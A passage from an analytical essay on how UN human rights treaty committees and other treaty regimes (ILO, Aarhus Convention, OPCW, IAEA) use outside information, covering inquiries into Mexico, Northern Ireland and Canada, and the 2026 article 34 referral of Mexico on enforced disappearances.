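Governments reasonably complain that the committees have too few resources. In the year it published the Nepal report, the torture committee met for about eight weeks, during which it reviewed 16 countries and decided 22 individual complaints on the merits. The members running an inquiry have only a few UN staff to help them and can lose their seats partway through. Ricardo Gil Lavedra, the member who first analysed the Peru material, was not re-elected, and González Poblete had to take over the file. The people who lead commissions of inquiry often work part-time too, but they have their own investigators, who can spend months looking for witnesses.

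Defenders of the committees can reply that an inquiry, unlike a trial, does not send anyone to prison, so the committee only has to show a pattern of abuse, not prove who did what in each case. A pattern can be clear even when many of the individual cases are doubtful.

This answer works well for Peru. González Poblete and Sørensen could not have investigated 517 cases in two weeks, but they could test whether the complaints fitted what they heard from officials and from prisoners they had picked themselves. It works less well for Nepal, because the committee tested none of the allegations first-hand and so depended on the reliability of the people who had collected them. Even so, Advocacy Forum's interviewers had reached far more detainees than two committee members could have met in a fortnight. A short visit would have been useful mainly for checking their work. For example, the members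 could have interviewed fifty randomly chosen detainees in some of the same police stations and compared the rates of allegations.

Expert visits can't settle disputes about cause or scale. For example, two visiting experts can't work out how much a benefit cut raised poverty, and more interviews would not help them much. They would need an economist and access to the government's data. A committee could commission an economic analysis if it had the money, or limit its findings to the losses that follow directly from the law that made the cut.

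## What happens after a finding

When a committee finishes an inquiry, it sends its findings to the government and waits for a reply. It can then publish the findings and keep asking what the government has done about them, but it has few other powers. Only the disappearances committee can bring a situation to the UN General Assembly, and it has done so once.

### Publication and follow-up

Under the torture convention, the committee can publish a summary of an inquiry's results in its annual report after consulting the state. The state can object but cannot block publication, and in 1996 the committee published its summary on Egypt over the government's objection. It has published a full report only when the government agreed, as Mexico, Brazil and later Nepal did. The protocols on children's rights and on economic and social rights also provide for a summary. The women's rights protocol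 requires only a yearly summary of its committee's activities, and the disability rights protocol does not mention publishing an inquiry's results.

The women's, children's and disability committees go further than these texts require. They now post their inquiry reports in full, usually with the government's observations, so that readers can compare the two.

Even a full report may leave out the evidence. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *Report on the investigation into Mexico* (2026) contains only the committee's conclusions and recommendations. Because the General Assembly limits the length of such reports, the committee put its factual findings in a separate paper on its website.

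Under the protocols, after the six months allowed for a government's first reply, the committee may ask what measures the government has taken and ask it to cover them in its next regular report. The torture convention has no such step for inquiries, so the Committee against Torture has to raise its findings at the state's regular reviews. These can be many years apart, and the UN's cash shortage is making the gaps longer. No committee can penalise a government for ignoring its recommendations, so most of the pressure has to come from people within the country who can use the findings, such as campaigners, judges and opposition politicians.

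### The disability inquiry on Mexico

The inquiry on Mexico concerned disabled people living in psychiatric hospitals, orphanages, shelters and group homes. It began with a petition from Disability Rights International, an organisation that has documented abuse in Mexican institutions since 2000. Committee members visited the country and interviewed people inside the institutions and people who had left. They met older women who had entered as children and never been able to return to their families. The committee adopted its report in August 2025 and published it in late March 2026. It posted Mexico's observations with the report, according to UN Geneva's *Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Concludes Thirty-Fourth Session*.

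The committee found that Mexican law still allows others to confine disabled people and treat them against their will. The federal health law, amended in 2013 and 2022, makes informed consent the general rule. But it has an exception, without clear criteria, for imminent risk to a person's life or physical integrity, and it still allows institutionalization as a last resort. The committee noted that this medical justification had been used with wide discretion. Many state laws also allow involuntary commitment of people whom the authorities consider dangerous. Family members or the directors of institutions usually receive the disability pension on the person's behalf.

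Inside the institutions, the committee found physical restraints, punishment rooms, rape, forced sterilisation and forced abortion. Some residents had lost their identities because staff had changed their names. Residents could complain only through complaint boxes, which they rarely used and which did not lead to investigations. Institutions often refused to admit civil society organisations, and the National Human Rights Commission censored its own findings for fear of reprisals.

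The committee found the violations both grave and systematic and, unlike in its report on Spain, gave separate reasons for each. It called them grave because institutions cause permanent harm and expose people to violence, and systematic because laws, policies and budgets keep the institutions going and most of the abuses go unpunished.

The number of disabled people in Mexico's institutions is harder to establish. OHCHR's *Independent living and community inclusion, access to justice, and reparations* (2026), the committee's public statement on the inquiry, cites an official count of 118,904 people in 4,701 institutions in 2015 and a 2020 figure of 53,862 children in welfare facilities. As the statement presents them, neither figure separates disabled people from other residents. The committee recommended that Mexico start collecting such data regularly.

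Some of the recommendations go further than many doctors and families would accept. The committee wants Mexico to close every institution, including small group homes, and holds that forced treatment is never justified, even in a psychiatric crisis. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors civil and political rights, accepts involuntary commitment as a last resort. A government could reasonably prefer that view, but it would still have to stop the rapes, forced sterilisations and uninvestigated deaths, which are wrong on either view.

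Mexico acknowledged the main point, that institutionalisation was a structural problem, and accepted the recommendations "as a guide", which is less than a promise to carry them out. The committee thanked Mexico for cooperating.

### The referral under article 34

That statement appeared on 27 March 2026. Six days later, the disappearances committee published a decision on Mexico, which Mexico's government rejected outright. The decision was the committee's first referral to the General Assembly under article 34 of the disappearances convention. Such a referral requires well-founded indications that enforced disappearance is widespread or systematic.

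The UN Committee on Enforced Disappearances had been trying to address the problem in Mexico for more than a decade. A 2025 committee document lists its attempts to visit the country. The committee received a request for a visit in 2012–2013, and in September 2013 Mexico said it would issue an invitation. From February 2014 to March 2020, Mexico either did not agree to the visit or postponed it. The visit took place in November 2021.

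The UN Committee on Enforced Disappearances had refused every earlier request from civil society organisations to use article 34, according to Just Security's *Widespread and Systematic Disappearances in Mexico* (2026), a legal analysis. FIDH, the International Federation for Human Rights, made the successful request on 11 February 2025, and on 4 April the committee decided by consensus to activate the procedure. Public reactions were so confused that five days later the committee issued a clarification, explaining that it would first ask Mexico for information and had not prejudged the next step (UN Committee on Enforced Disappearances, 2025).

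Mexico sent an 87-page reply in September 2025. The committee made its decision on 19 March 2026 (Plachta, 2026, *UN Committee on Enforced Disappearances Refers Mexico to the UN General Assembly*) and published it on 2 April.

### The evidence and the prima facie test

The committee used material from civil society, Mexico's reply and its own records since 2012, including those from its visit and relatives' urgent requests to search for particular people. The committee's chair, Juan Pablo Albán Alencastro, said in Aristegui Noticias' *'Déjense ayudar'* (2026) that Mexico's official register of missing people, which was central, grew from 96,000 entries at the time of the visit to more than 134,000 by the time of the decision. Over the same period, the number of unidentified bodies held by forensic services rose from 52,000 to 72,000. The committee also cited more than 4,500 clandestine graves.

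FIDH's *Committee on Enforced Disappearances refers situation in Mexico* (2026) describes a government review of the register, which suggested that about 31 per cent of the people listed had shown signs of activity in state records and might be alive. Another 36 per cent of entries lacked enough information to identify anyone. That left 43,128 complete records of people with no sign of life. FIDH objects that the government did not consult the families, and that many entries are incomplete because officials failed to investigate.

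Even the government's lowest figure is disastrous, but neither figure shows how many of these people were victims of enforced disappearance. Under article 2 of the convention, an enforced disappearance must involve state agents or people acting with the state's "authorization, support or acquiescence". The committee conceded that the register does not clearly show such involvement.

The evidence of official involvement comes mainly from local patterns. FIDH had documented collusion between criminal groups and police or local governments in Coahuila, Nayarit and Veracruz, mostly between 2009 and 2017. It also submitted cases from 2024 and 2025, particularly in Jalisco and Nayarit. The lack of punishment supports the claim that officials tolerated the practice. At the time of the committee's visit, the courts had heard only 2 to 6 per cent of cases and delivered 36 judgments nationwide.

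Under article 34, the UN Committee on Enforced Disappearances has to decide only whether, prima facie (on first appearance), it has detailed and precise information from a reliable source that points to events within its mandate. Its press release on the decision, *Mexico* (2026), states that the committee "does not act as a commission of inquiry" and need not reach a factual conclusion. In 2025 the committee had explained that the information must give rise to "sufficient concern", a lower standard than the "reasonable grounds to believe" that commissions of inquiry use.

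A low threshold makes sense for a step meant to bring help quickly, but most people will read the words "crimes against humanity" as a verdict. The committee concluded only that the information "appears to contain" well-founded indications of such crimes. At one point in its explainer, FIDH drops that qualification and reports that the committee concluded that the crimes "have been, and continue to be, committed".

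However, the committee could hardly have avoided the term "crime against humanity". Article 5 of the convention applies it to widespread or systematic enforced disappearance, so a referral under article 34 implies it. The committee also stressed that it had found no evidence of a federal policy to make people disappear.

Mexico called the decision biased. The government argued that it dealt mainly with events from 2009 to 2017 in four states, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico rejects UN findings that country's enforced disappearances are crimes against humanity*. The government also complained that the committee had refused to study updated information about reforms such as a national search alert. The committee answered that attacks on civilians need not cover a whole country to be crimes against humanity, and said it had "taken note" of material that arrived after it adopted the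 decision. It is unclear whether the reforms would have changed the outcome, since they came after years in which the committee saw no substantial improvement.

### Disappearances by criminal groups

The main legal dispute is whether disappearances committed by cartels count under the convention. Mexico argues that criminals carry out many disappearances without any help from the state, and that these fall outside the definition of enforced disappearance in article 2. In its view, article 5 covers only disappearances that meet that definition, however many others there are.

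The committee answered that in some of the cases it had substantiated information that officials took part directly in the disappearance, or authorised, supported or acquiesced in it. FIDH notes that the committee also counts it as acquiescence when the authorities know that people keep disappearing and do too little to prevent, investigate or punish it. Albán said that organised crime was the main perpetrator, but that municipal and state officials had taken part in many cases. He said that Mexico's representative, the deputy interior minister Arturo Medina Padilla, had acknowledged this at the UN.

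The committee's second, more ambitious answer relies on Article 5, which refers to crimes against humanity "as defined in applicable international law". For Mexico, that law includes the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, under which an organisation other than a state can commit crimes against humanity. The committee therefore holds, as it did in a general statement in 2023, that disappearances by a non-state group are enforced disappearances if they form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, even if the state was not involved.

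Mexico can make a respectable case against this second answer from the wording of the two treaties. Article 3 of the convention separately requires states to investigate disappearances carried out without state involvement, which suggests that the drafters considered them a different problem. The Rome Statute's definition of enforced disappearance refers to "a State or a political organization", and it is hard to call a drug cartel a political organisation, even one that controls a town and may in some sense govern it.

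In its reply, Mexico also questioned the committee's power to interpret the convention in this way, pointing out that an expert body's statement is not by itself an agreement among the states that joined the treaty. Just Security finds the reply inconsistent because Mexico also asks the committee to follow the case law of the International Criminal Court, which the committee believes it is already doing. Mexico is right that the committee's reading does not bind it, but the committee can make a referral without Mexico's agreement because article 34 depends on what the information "appears" to the committee to show.

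The evidence of collusion would probably be enough to support the referral. It covers several states and many years, with few prosecutions, which seems sufficient for a prima facie case of systematic enforced disappearance. The broader theory extends the committee's concern to many more victims, but it also let Mexico argue about definitions instead of the collusion.

Mexico also argued that article 34 was meant for states whose authorities refuse to act or cooperate, but the article contains no such condition. The decision, issued in Spanish (UN Committee on Enforced Disappearances, 2026), quotes one of the committee's own rules, which refers to "widespread *and* systematic" disappearances. The treaty requires only one or the other, and the committee found both.

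### What the General Assembly did

The committee asked the Assembly to consider providing technical cooperation, money and specialists for searches, forensic work and criminal investigations. It also called for a mechanism to uncover the truth and protect the families who do much of the searching.

On 20 October 2026, Albán presented the situation to the Third Committee, where the Assembly's member states discuss human rights. Diario de Yucatán's *Alerta la ONU por desapariciones forzadas en México* (2026) reported that he asked them to consider it urgently. Mexico had sent a delegation to New York to make its own case. A few days earlier, Medina Padilla had told the UN that the authorities had located more than 16,000 people in 2026 and that 2025 reforms required officials to open an investigation into every reported disappearance, according to Cuarto Poder's *Desapariciones llegarán ante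 la Asamblea General*.

On 26 October he announced that no member state had proposed a resolution or any other action, and that no further procedure was under way. Quadratín Guerrero's *Rechaza México interpretación de la ONU sobre desapariciones forzadas* (2026) reports this statement, which is the government's own account. By early December there was no public sign that the Assembly had acted. The strongest step any committee has taken had led only to a debate, about twenty months after FIDH's request.

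Article 34 does not require the Assembly to respond, and a resolution needs at least one government willing to propose it. Few governments gain from proposing one on Mexico. Some may also have held back out of concern that the United States would misuse the referral. Just Security had warned in advance that the United States could use it to justify "law enforcement operations" against Mexico as part of its campaign against the cartels.

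The referral may still have some effect, because Mexico can ask for help without a resolution. Albán said he did not expect Mexico to accept the committee's interpretation, only the international cooperation. The government has said it will keep supplying information, according to El Imparcial's *México asegura que la Asamblea General de la ONU ya no tomará* (2026), but it has not publicly accepted the truth mechanism the committee proposed.

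### Abortion in Northern Ireland

The clearest case of a government acting on an inquiry comes from the women's committee. In December 2010 organisations asked it to investigate Northern Ireland, where abortion was punishable by life imprisonment unless the woman's life was threatened or she risked serious long-term or permanent damage to her health. Committee members visited in September 2016, and the committee published its report in February 2018.

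The committee found grave violations because the law forced women to continue pregnancies after rape or incest, or when the foetus had a severe impairment. It found systematic violations because the state deliberately made abortion a crime, which left women to continue the pregnancy, travel elsewhere for an abortion or take abortion pills illegally. In paragraphs 85 and 86 of its report, the committee recommended repealing the criminal offences, widening the grounds for abortion, and improving services and sex education.

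The British government maintained that abortion was a matter for Northern Ireland's own institutions, but these had not functioned since January 2017. In July 2019 Parliament had to pass a bill to deal with their absence. The Labour MP Stella Creasy proposed an amendment on abortion, and the House of Commons approved it by 332 votes to 99. Section 9 of the resulting Northern Ireland (Executive Formation etc) Act 2019 required the government to ensure that the recommendations in paragraphs 85 and 86 were implemented. The criminal provisions lapsed on 22 October 2019, and regulations the following spring allowed abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

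Some reform would probably have come without the inquiry, because Northern Ireland's abortion law was already under pressure from elsewhere. In 2017 Creasy won funding for women from Northern Ireland to have abortions in England. In May 2018 voters in the Republic of Ireland decided by a two-thirds majority to remove their constitutional ban on abortion. In June a majority of the UK Supreme Court judges concluded that Northern Ireland's law violated human rights in cases of rape, incest and fatal foetal abnormality, although the court dismissed the case on a technical ground. Belfast had no functioning assembly, which gave Parliament an unusual opportunity to act.

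The inquiry seems to have affected how far the reform went. The Supreme Court's reasoning called for exceptions in a few tragic situations, but the Act removed the criminal offences entirely, as the committee had recommended. The report gave MPs a set of requirements, and a treaty obligation to cite against the objection that Parliament should leave the matter to Northern Ireland. The legal duty still applied after the vote, and the British government relied on it to intervene when Northern Ireland's health department failed to commission full services. In late 2022, the British government took over the commissioning.

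This success also shows that the committees do not always agree. In 2017 the disability committee urged the United Kingdom not to permit abortion specifically because of foetal impairment. A few months later the women's committee recommended permitting abortion on that ground, though it added that the law should not reinforce stereotypes about disabled people.

### Missing and murdered Indigenous women in Canada

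In Canada, the government did what the women's committee had recommended, but the committee probably had less influence on that decision. The Native Women's Association of Canada and the Feminist Alliance for International Action asked the committee to investigate in 2011, and two members visited in September 2013. In March 2015 the committee reported that Canada had committed grave violations by failing to protect Indigenous women and to investigate promptly and thoroughly when they disappeared or died. One of its 38 recommendations was a national public inquiry.

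Stephen Harper's Conservative government refused. In December 2015, nine months after the committee's report, Justin Trudeau's new Liberal government announced a national inquiry. It began work in September 2016 and published its final report in June 2019, with 231 "calls for justice".

That sequence is less impressive given that others had also asked for an inquiry. Indigenous organisations had campaigned for one for years, and the provincial premiers endorsed the idea in July 2013. In 2014 the federal police counted 1,181 Indigenous women and girls who had been murdered or were missing in suspicious circumstances since 1980, which made the scale of the problem hard to dispute. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights supported a national inquiry in January 2015. So did Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission in June, after investigating the boarding schools to which the state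 had sent Indigenous children. Both main opposition parties promised an inquiry before the October election.

The change of government best explains the decision. The committee's report gave campaigners another authority to cite and may have strengthened an already popular demand, but Trudeau would very likely have kept his promise without it. In Northern Ireland, by contrast, the report's influence is clear because the statute cites paragraphs from it.

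The women's committee had also argued that Canada should address the poverty and discrimination that put Indigenous women at risk. The national inquiry examined these problems at much greater length. Its commissioners worked for nearly three years and heard from well over a thousand family members and survivors, which a committee could not have done in a five-day visit. Where a state is willing to investigate itself, a short international inquiry may be most useful as an argument for a longer national one.

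### How many inquiries there have been

By December 2026 the committees had published the results of at least 25 inquiries. The disappearances committee had also made three visits under its equivalent procedure.

| Committee | Published results | States |
|---|---|---|
| Torture | 11 | Turkey, Egypt (twice), Peru, Sri Lanka, Mexico, Serbia and Montenegro, Brazil, Nepal, Lebanon, Belarus |
| Women | 8 | Mexico, Canada, Philippines, Kyrgyzstan, United Kingdom, Mali, South Africa, Poland |
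| Disabilities | 4 | United Kingdom, Spain, Hungary, Mexico |
| Children | 2 | Chile, France |
| Enforced disappearances | 3 visits | Mexico, Iraq, Colombia |
| Economic and social rights | None | None |

Committees have published fewer than one inquiry a year since the first, on Turkey. This count excludes confidential inquiries, so the real number could be higher. Inquiries do not always reach the result that the senders of the reports wanted. In 2002 the torture committee reported a disturbing number of torture cases in Sri Lanka but concluded that the practice was not systematic.

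The women's procedure started especially slowly. O'Rourke (2019), in *Bridging the Enforcement Gap?*, observed that it "appeared to languish for fourteen years", with one report in 2005 and the next two in 2015. Supporters had hoped it would make up for the weak enforcement of the women's convention, get governments to comply, and correct an old bias in human rights work towards civil and political rights. O'Rourke found these hopes largely unmet, and thought this confirmed long-standing feminist criticisms of human rights law. She still saw significant potential in the procedure and proposed ways to make it more effective.

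Her criticism of the pace is now somewhat dated, because seven of the committee's eight published inquiries have appeared since 2015. Their subjects include contraception in the Philippines, bride kidnapping in Kyrgyzstan, female genital mutilation in Mali and domestic violence in South Africa. Most of this harm happens in clinics and homes rather than in the prisons that dominate the torture committee's work. Her finding on compliance has held up better. The best evidence against it is the Northern Ireland Act, passed five months after her article appeared, but the Act depended on an unusual political situation, and no other inquiry has had such a direct effect on a country's law.

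### Do inquiries fall mostly on states that consent?

Every state in the table had formally accepted the procedure that the committee used. The table cannot include states that opted out of the procedure or never joined the treaty. But opting out of one committee's inquiries does not protect a state from another's. Poland has opted out of inquiries by the torture committee but accepted those of the women's committee, which reported in 2024 that Poland's abortion laws violated women's rights.

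Of the 14 inquiries by the women's, disability and children's committees, seven concerned Canada, the United Kingdom or members of the European Union. Half is much more than these countries' likely share of the world's worst human rights violations. But these states ratified the protocols that allow inquiries, let investigators in and have well-funded organisations that can write a submission without fear of arrest. None of the torture committee's 11 inquiries concerned a country in that group. Its inquiry power comes with the main convention unless a state opts out, so it covers many more repressive governments. The subject must also explain part of the difference, since systematic torture is rare in rich democracies.

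Mexico has faced three inquiries, a visit from the disappearances committee and the only referral to the General Assembly. It has serious problems, but it has also accepted an unusually large number of procedures and often let committees visit. A government deciding whether to join a protocol could conclude from this that openness attracts criticism. The disability committee publicly praised Mexico for its cooperation, which could support the opposite conclusion, but such praise wins a government few votes.

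A state that has accepted the inquiry procedure may still refuse to cooperate with an inquiry. Egypt and Nepal both kept the torture committee out, but it made findings against them anyway. Belarus rejected the allegations against it from the start. An early acceptance can therefore bind a later, less willing government, which is a good reason to seek acceptances before a crisis.

A political body can still act when a state has not consented to a treaty. Under Bashar al-Assad, Syria never joined the disappearances convention, so the committee could not refer its case to another body, although more than 100,000 people were missing there. The General Assembly needed neither a referral nor Syria's consent. In June 2023 it voted 83 to 11, with 62 abstentions, to create an institution to find out what had happened to the missing and to support their families.

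## How labour, environmental and arms control treaties handle outside reports

The human rights committees accept information from anyone but need a government's permission to enter its country. Other treaties set different rules. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency founded in 1919, lets trade unions and employers start cases. The Aarhus Convention, a mostly European treaty on environmental information, lets any member of the public do so. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only a state can demand an inspection, but the accused state has no right to refuse it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) takes information from anyone and decides for itself what to do with it.

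| System | Who can start an investigation | On what evidence | Who can block it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | Unions, employers, other states, Conference delegates or the Governing Body | A specific alleged breach of a labour convention, normally one the state has ratified | The Governing Body, by not appointing a commission | Recommendations, then measures under article 33 |
| Aarhus Convention | Any member of the public, or a state | A written, signed account with supporting material | The committee, if it finds the case inadmissible | Findings, which the member states can endorse; loss of privileges |
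| Chemical Weapons Convention | Only a State party | The information behind its concern | Three quarters of the Executive Council, within 12 hours | A report to all member states; referral to the UN |
| IAEA | The agency itself | Signs that the state's own declarations are inadequate, whoever supplies them | In practice the state, by refusing entry | A finding of non-compliance; referral to the UN Security Council |

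### Unions, employers and the ILO

Employers and workers hold half of the 56 seats on the ILO's Governing Body, and governments hold the rest. A union or employers' organisation can file a "representation" alleging that a state is not observing a labour convention it has ratified. Three members of the Governing Body, one from each group, examine it and invite the government to reply. An individual worker cannot file one and has to persuade a union to do it.

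A "complaint" under article 26 of the ILO's constitution is more serious. Another state that has ratified the same convention can file one, and so can any delegate to the annual International Labour Conference, where each country's delegation includes a worker and an employer. The Governing Body can also act without a complaint. It can then appoint a commission of inquiry, usually made up of three independent people, but does not have to. When workers' delegates complained about Bangladesh in 2019, the government drew up a road map of reforms instead, and the ILO (2026) still lists a progress report on it among the Governing Body's business. The threat of an inquiry may have encouraged some reforms, but after seven years that threat is probably weak.

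An ILO commission of inquiry can investigate a state that refuses it entry. Twenty-five workers' delegates complained in 1996 about forced labour in Myanmar. The military government refused to admit the commission, which instead interviewed about 250 people, many of them in neighbouring countries, and concluded that forced labour was widespread and systematic. A government has three months to accept a commission's recommendations or take the dispute to the International Court of Justice. If the government does not carry out the recommendations, article 33 of the ILO constitution lets the Governing Body recommend to the Conference whatever action it considers "wise and expedient".

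The Conference first used article 33 in 2000, against Myanmar, asking governments, employers and unions to make sure that their dealings with the country did not support forced labour. Myanmar accepted an ILO liaison officer in 2002 and agreed in 2007 that victims could bring complaints to that office. The ILO lifted its measures in 2012 and 2013. Western sanctions were also hurting the government during these years, so the resolution's effect is hard to separate from theirs. However, the complaints scheme was the ILO's own, and it gave individual workers a channel that the ILO constitution does not.

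Belarus was the second case. A commission of inquiry reported in 2004 that the authorities were interfering in trade unions. The government ignored most of the recommendations, and in recent years it has imprisoned union leaders and closed down independent unions. In March 2023 the Governing Body froze all ILO engagement with the government except work on the recommendations, according to Scoop's *Belarus*. That June, the Conference invoked article 33 by 301 votes to 54, with 108 abstentions, according to *The ILC adopted a resolution on Belarus* from Salidarnast, a Belarusian trade union news site.

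The vote has changed little. Belarus does not recognise the ILO's special envoy, Lelio Bentes Correa, and in November 2025 it again gave the Governing Body no new information, according to Salidarnast's *Now authorities accuse ILO itself* (2025). Two union leaders, Alexandr Yaroshuk and Gennady Fedynich, left prison in 2025, and Charter 97 (2025) reports that the Governing Body asked the government to return their passports and pensions. But Yaroshuk's release followed talks with the United States, which eased sanctions on the Belarusian state airline, so the ILO deserves little credit for it. Yaroshuk counts 20 colleagues still in prison, according to Reform.news' *ILO Demands That Belarusian Authorities Return Passports to Former Political Prisoners*. In March 2026 the Governing Body again voted to express serious concern, according to Salidarnast's *The ILO Governing Body calls on Belarus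 to cooperate*.

The third case was Myanmar again. After the 2021 coup the Governing Body appointed a new commission, which the junta also kept out. The commission found far-reaching violations of the conventions on forced labour and freedom of association. On 5 June 2025 the Conference invoked article 33 by consensus, according to ITUC-Asia Pacific's *ILO invokes Article 33 on Myanmar* (2025). The human rights organisation Fortify Rights (2025) says that in its resolution the Conference asked governments, companies and unions to review their investments and supply chains, and the flow of weapons, jet fuel and money to the junta.

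The junta called the resolution "politically motivated", according to The Star's *Myanmar junta says UN labour resolution politically motivated* (2025). Its labour ministry said no business would be affected, according to Eleven Myanmar's *Ministry of Labour dismisses impact of ILO resolution on Myanmar businesses* (2025). The ministry was exaggerating, but the ILO cannot impose sanctions, and each government decides how to respond. In a March 2026 statement from its diplomatic service, EEAS, the European Union complained of "continued and deliberate non-compliance". When the Conference held a special sitting on Myanmar that June, the union federation IndustriALL (2026) was still asking governments to impose sanctions and end trade preferences.

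### The Aarhus committee and the European Union

The Aarhus Convention, signed in 1998, gives people rights to obtain environmental information, take part in environmental decisions and challenge those decisions in court. Its compliance committee has nine independent experts, and both governments and environmental organisations can nominate candidates. Any person or organisation can send the committee a "communication" alleging a breach, without having to show personal harm. Senders must give their names but can ask the committee to keep them confidential. The committee considers whether senders could have gone to a national court, but does not strictly require them to have done so. A state that joins can refuse to have communications about it considered for at most four years.

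The committee works much more openly than a human rights committee conducting an inquiry. It publishes the correspondence and hears both sides in public. It also acted early to avoid one cause of delay in Geneva, the wait for the next meeting. According to UNECE (2005), the UN regional commission that hosts the convention, members were already making preliminary decisions on admissibility by email.

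Members of the public bring nearly all of the cases before the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee. Government of Ireland's *Consultation on the draft Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee (ACCC) Plan of Action* (2022) reports nine accepted cases about Ireland since December 2013, all from members of the public. UNECE's *Compliance by the European Community with Its Obligations under the Convention* (2008) records a case that a Lithuanian community association brought against the whole European Community. States have complained about each other only a handful of times. The committee has made so many findings that the European Environmental Bureau's compilation of its case law (2026) sorts them by individual paragraphs of the convention, down to separate grounds for refusing a request for information. With about 25 published inquiries between them, the human rights committees offer governments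 and campaigners no comparable guidance.

The committee's best-known case began in 2008, when the environmental law group ClientEarth complained that people could rarely challenge EU decisions in the EU's own courts. To sue, they had to show that a decision concerned them individually, which is almost impossible when a decision on pesticides or fishing affects everyone. Organisations could ask an EU institution to review its own decision only if the decision was addressed to particular parties. The committee issued its first findings in 2011, waited for the courts to rule in related cases, and completed its findings in March 2017. ClientEarth reports that the committee found the courts' test still blocked individuals and organisations from suing, and that the limit on internal review also broke the convention.

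The Meeting of the Parties, where the convention's member states usually decide by consensus, had to endorse the findings. The European Commission proposed that the EU vote against endorsing them, which Greens/EFA complained about in *Commission’s embarrassing reaction on access to justice on environmental matters* (2017). No party had ever blocked the endorsement of a finding that it was not complying with the convention. The meeting put off the decision for four years.

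In October 2021 the EU changed its law so that organisations, and later some groups of citizens, could seek review of a much wider range of decisions. The meeting endorsed the findings the same month, nearly 13 years after ClientEarth's complaint. The reform did not change the courts' own test for lawsuits, and it left out decisions approving state aid, which McGlone discusses. In a second case, brought by two organisations, the committee found that the EU had also breached the convention by not letting the public challenge these decisions.

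This is a success, since an organisation with no official standing got one of the world's most powerful legislators to rewrite a regulation. But it depended on a defendant that cared about its reputation for following the rules. Belarus reacted differently, and in 2021 dissolved Ecohome, an environmental organisation that had brought a case against it. The parties suspended the country's special rights and privileges under the convention, and in 2022 Belarus withdrew from the treaty.

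### Challenge inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* contains the strongest inspection power in any of these systems. Any State party that suspects another of a breach can request a challenge inspection of any site in that state. The request must include the information that caused the concern. The Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the system, checks that the request is complete and can give the accused state as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive.

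The Executive Council, which has 41 member states, can stop the inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Three quarters of all members, or 31, must vote to stop it within 12 hours, so the inspection goes ahead if eleven members do not vote against it. The two states in the dispute cannot take part in the decision.

The accused state has some protection. It can shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and the convention's detailed rules give it up to 108 hours after the team arrives to let inspectors inside the site. The Council can also consider making a state that abuses the procedure pay some of the cost.

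OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirmed in July 2025 that no state had used this power since the convention took effect in 1997. None appears to have used it since then, even though Sudan has become an obvious candidate.

The United States announced in April 2025 that Sudan's army had used chemical weapons the year before, during its war with the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. Sudan denied this and appointed a national committee, which reported finding no evidence. The United States rejected the committee as a substitute for independent verification and added new sanctions in July 2026 (Flatoff, 2026, *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*). Sudan's government replied that the United States had ignored its invitation to send experts (Sudan Tribune, 2026). It has also said it is ready to work with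 the OPCW (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Sudan Opens Door to Int’l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations*).

Much of the public evidence comes from people with no right to start an inspection. The Washington Post obtained videos, documents and messages that pointed to a secret programme to make chlorine bombs. Former OPCW officials reportedly interviewed eight witnesses in Nairobi. The National (2026) showed some of the material to specialists. Lennie Phillips, a former OPCW investigator, thought it "consistent with a chemical weapons programme" but not enough to show that anyone had used the weapons. An inspection could help resolve that uncertainty. In October, African rights groups urged Sudan to open its sites to inspectors (The National, *African NGO forum urges Sudan to open sites to chemical weapons inspectors*, 2026).

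The OPCW's staff cannot respond to such appeals by themselves. In October 2025 the Director-General at the time told the Council that its staff "cannot initiate any investigation" (OPCW (2025)). Several states have since asked Sudan for clarification, a milder procedure that gives the accused state ten days to answer. On 23 November 2026 the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, offered Sudan technical help and asked states to share what they knew, according to *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik.

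*Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan* (Matiashe, 2026) reported that the next day the member states approved a list of African members of the Executive Council that leaves Sudan out from May 2027. The United States (2026) had warned in March that it would reconsider its approach to Sudan's seat. Rwanda also lost its place, so normal rotation may partly explain the change.

### Why states hold back

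The most likely reason is that a challenge inspection can go badly for the state that requests it. If inspectors find nothing, the accused government can claim they have cleared it, even if it moved the weapons in the days before they got in. The risk is greater with chlorine, which disperses quickly and has ordinary uses such as treating water. A government that relies on intelligence may also have to reveal some of it in the request, whereas it can impose sanctions without showing anyone its evidence.

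States may also worry that requesting a challenge inspection would invite one in return. The United States passed a law in 1998 that allows its president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which would make it awkward to insist that Sudan has no such right. In the convention's first years, the United States accused Iran of violating it and did not request a challenge inspection then either. The longer states go without requesting one, the more hostile the first request will probably look.

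Finally, states have found easier alternatives. The OPCW has sent missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Germany, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, usually at the request or with the consent of the government concerned. The United Kingdom, for example, asked for help in 2018 after a former Russian spy was poisoned in Salisbury. Such a mission can identify a poison but cannot inspect a laboratory in the country suspected of making it.

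*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested an inspection instead of bombing Syria in April 2018. An inspection would have been less dangerous. But an OPCW team was already on its way to Douma, the site of the alleged attack, with Syria's consent, and it still could not safely reach the site until about a week after the strikes. A legal right of entry would not by itself have made the site safe to reach, and it would not make sites safe in Sudan, where the war continues.

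The procedure might also face practical problems. As of May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 members had not met its requirement to name an airport or other point of entry for inspectors.

### How the IAEA uses outside information

The IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Most of its evidence comes from states, which send about 700,000 accounting entries a year, and from its own inspections. Until 1991 it concentrated on the facilities states declared. Then the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme showed that a state could pass these inspections while developing weapons at undeclared sites. The agency set up a unit to study open sources and began to assess each country as a whole. *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, published by the Arms Control Association, traces this change.

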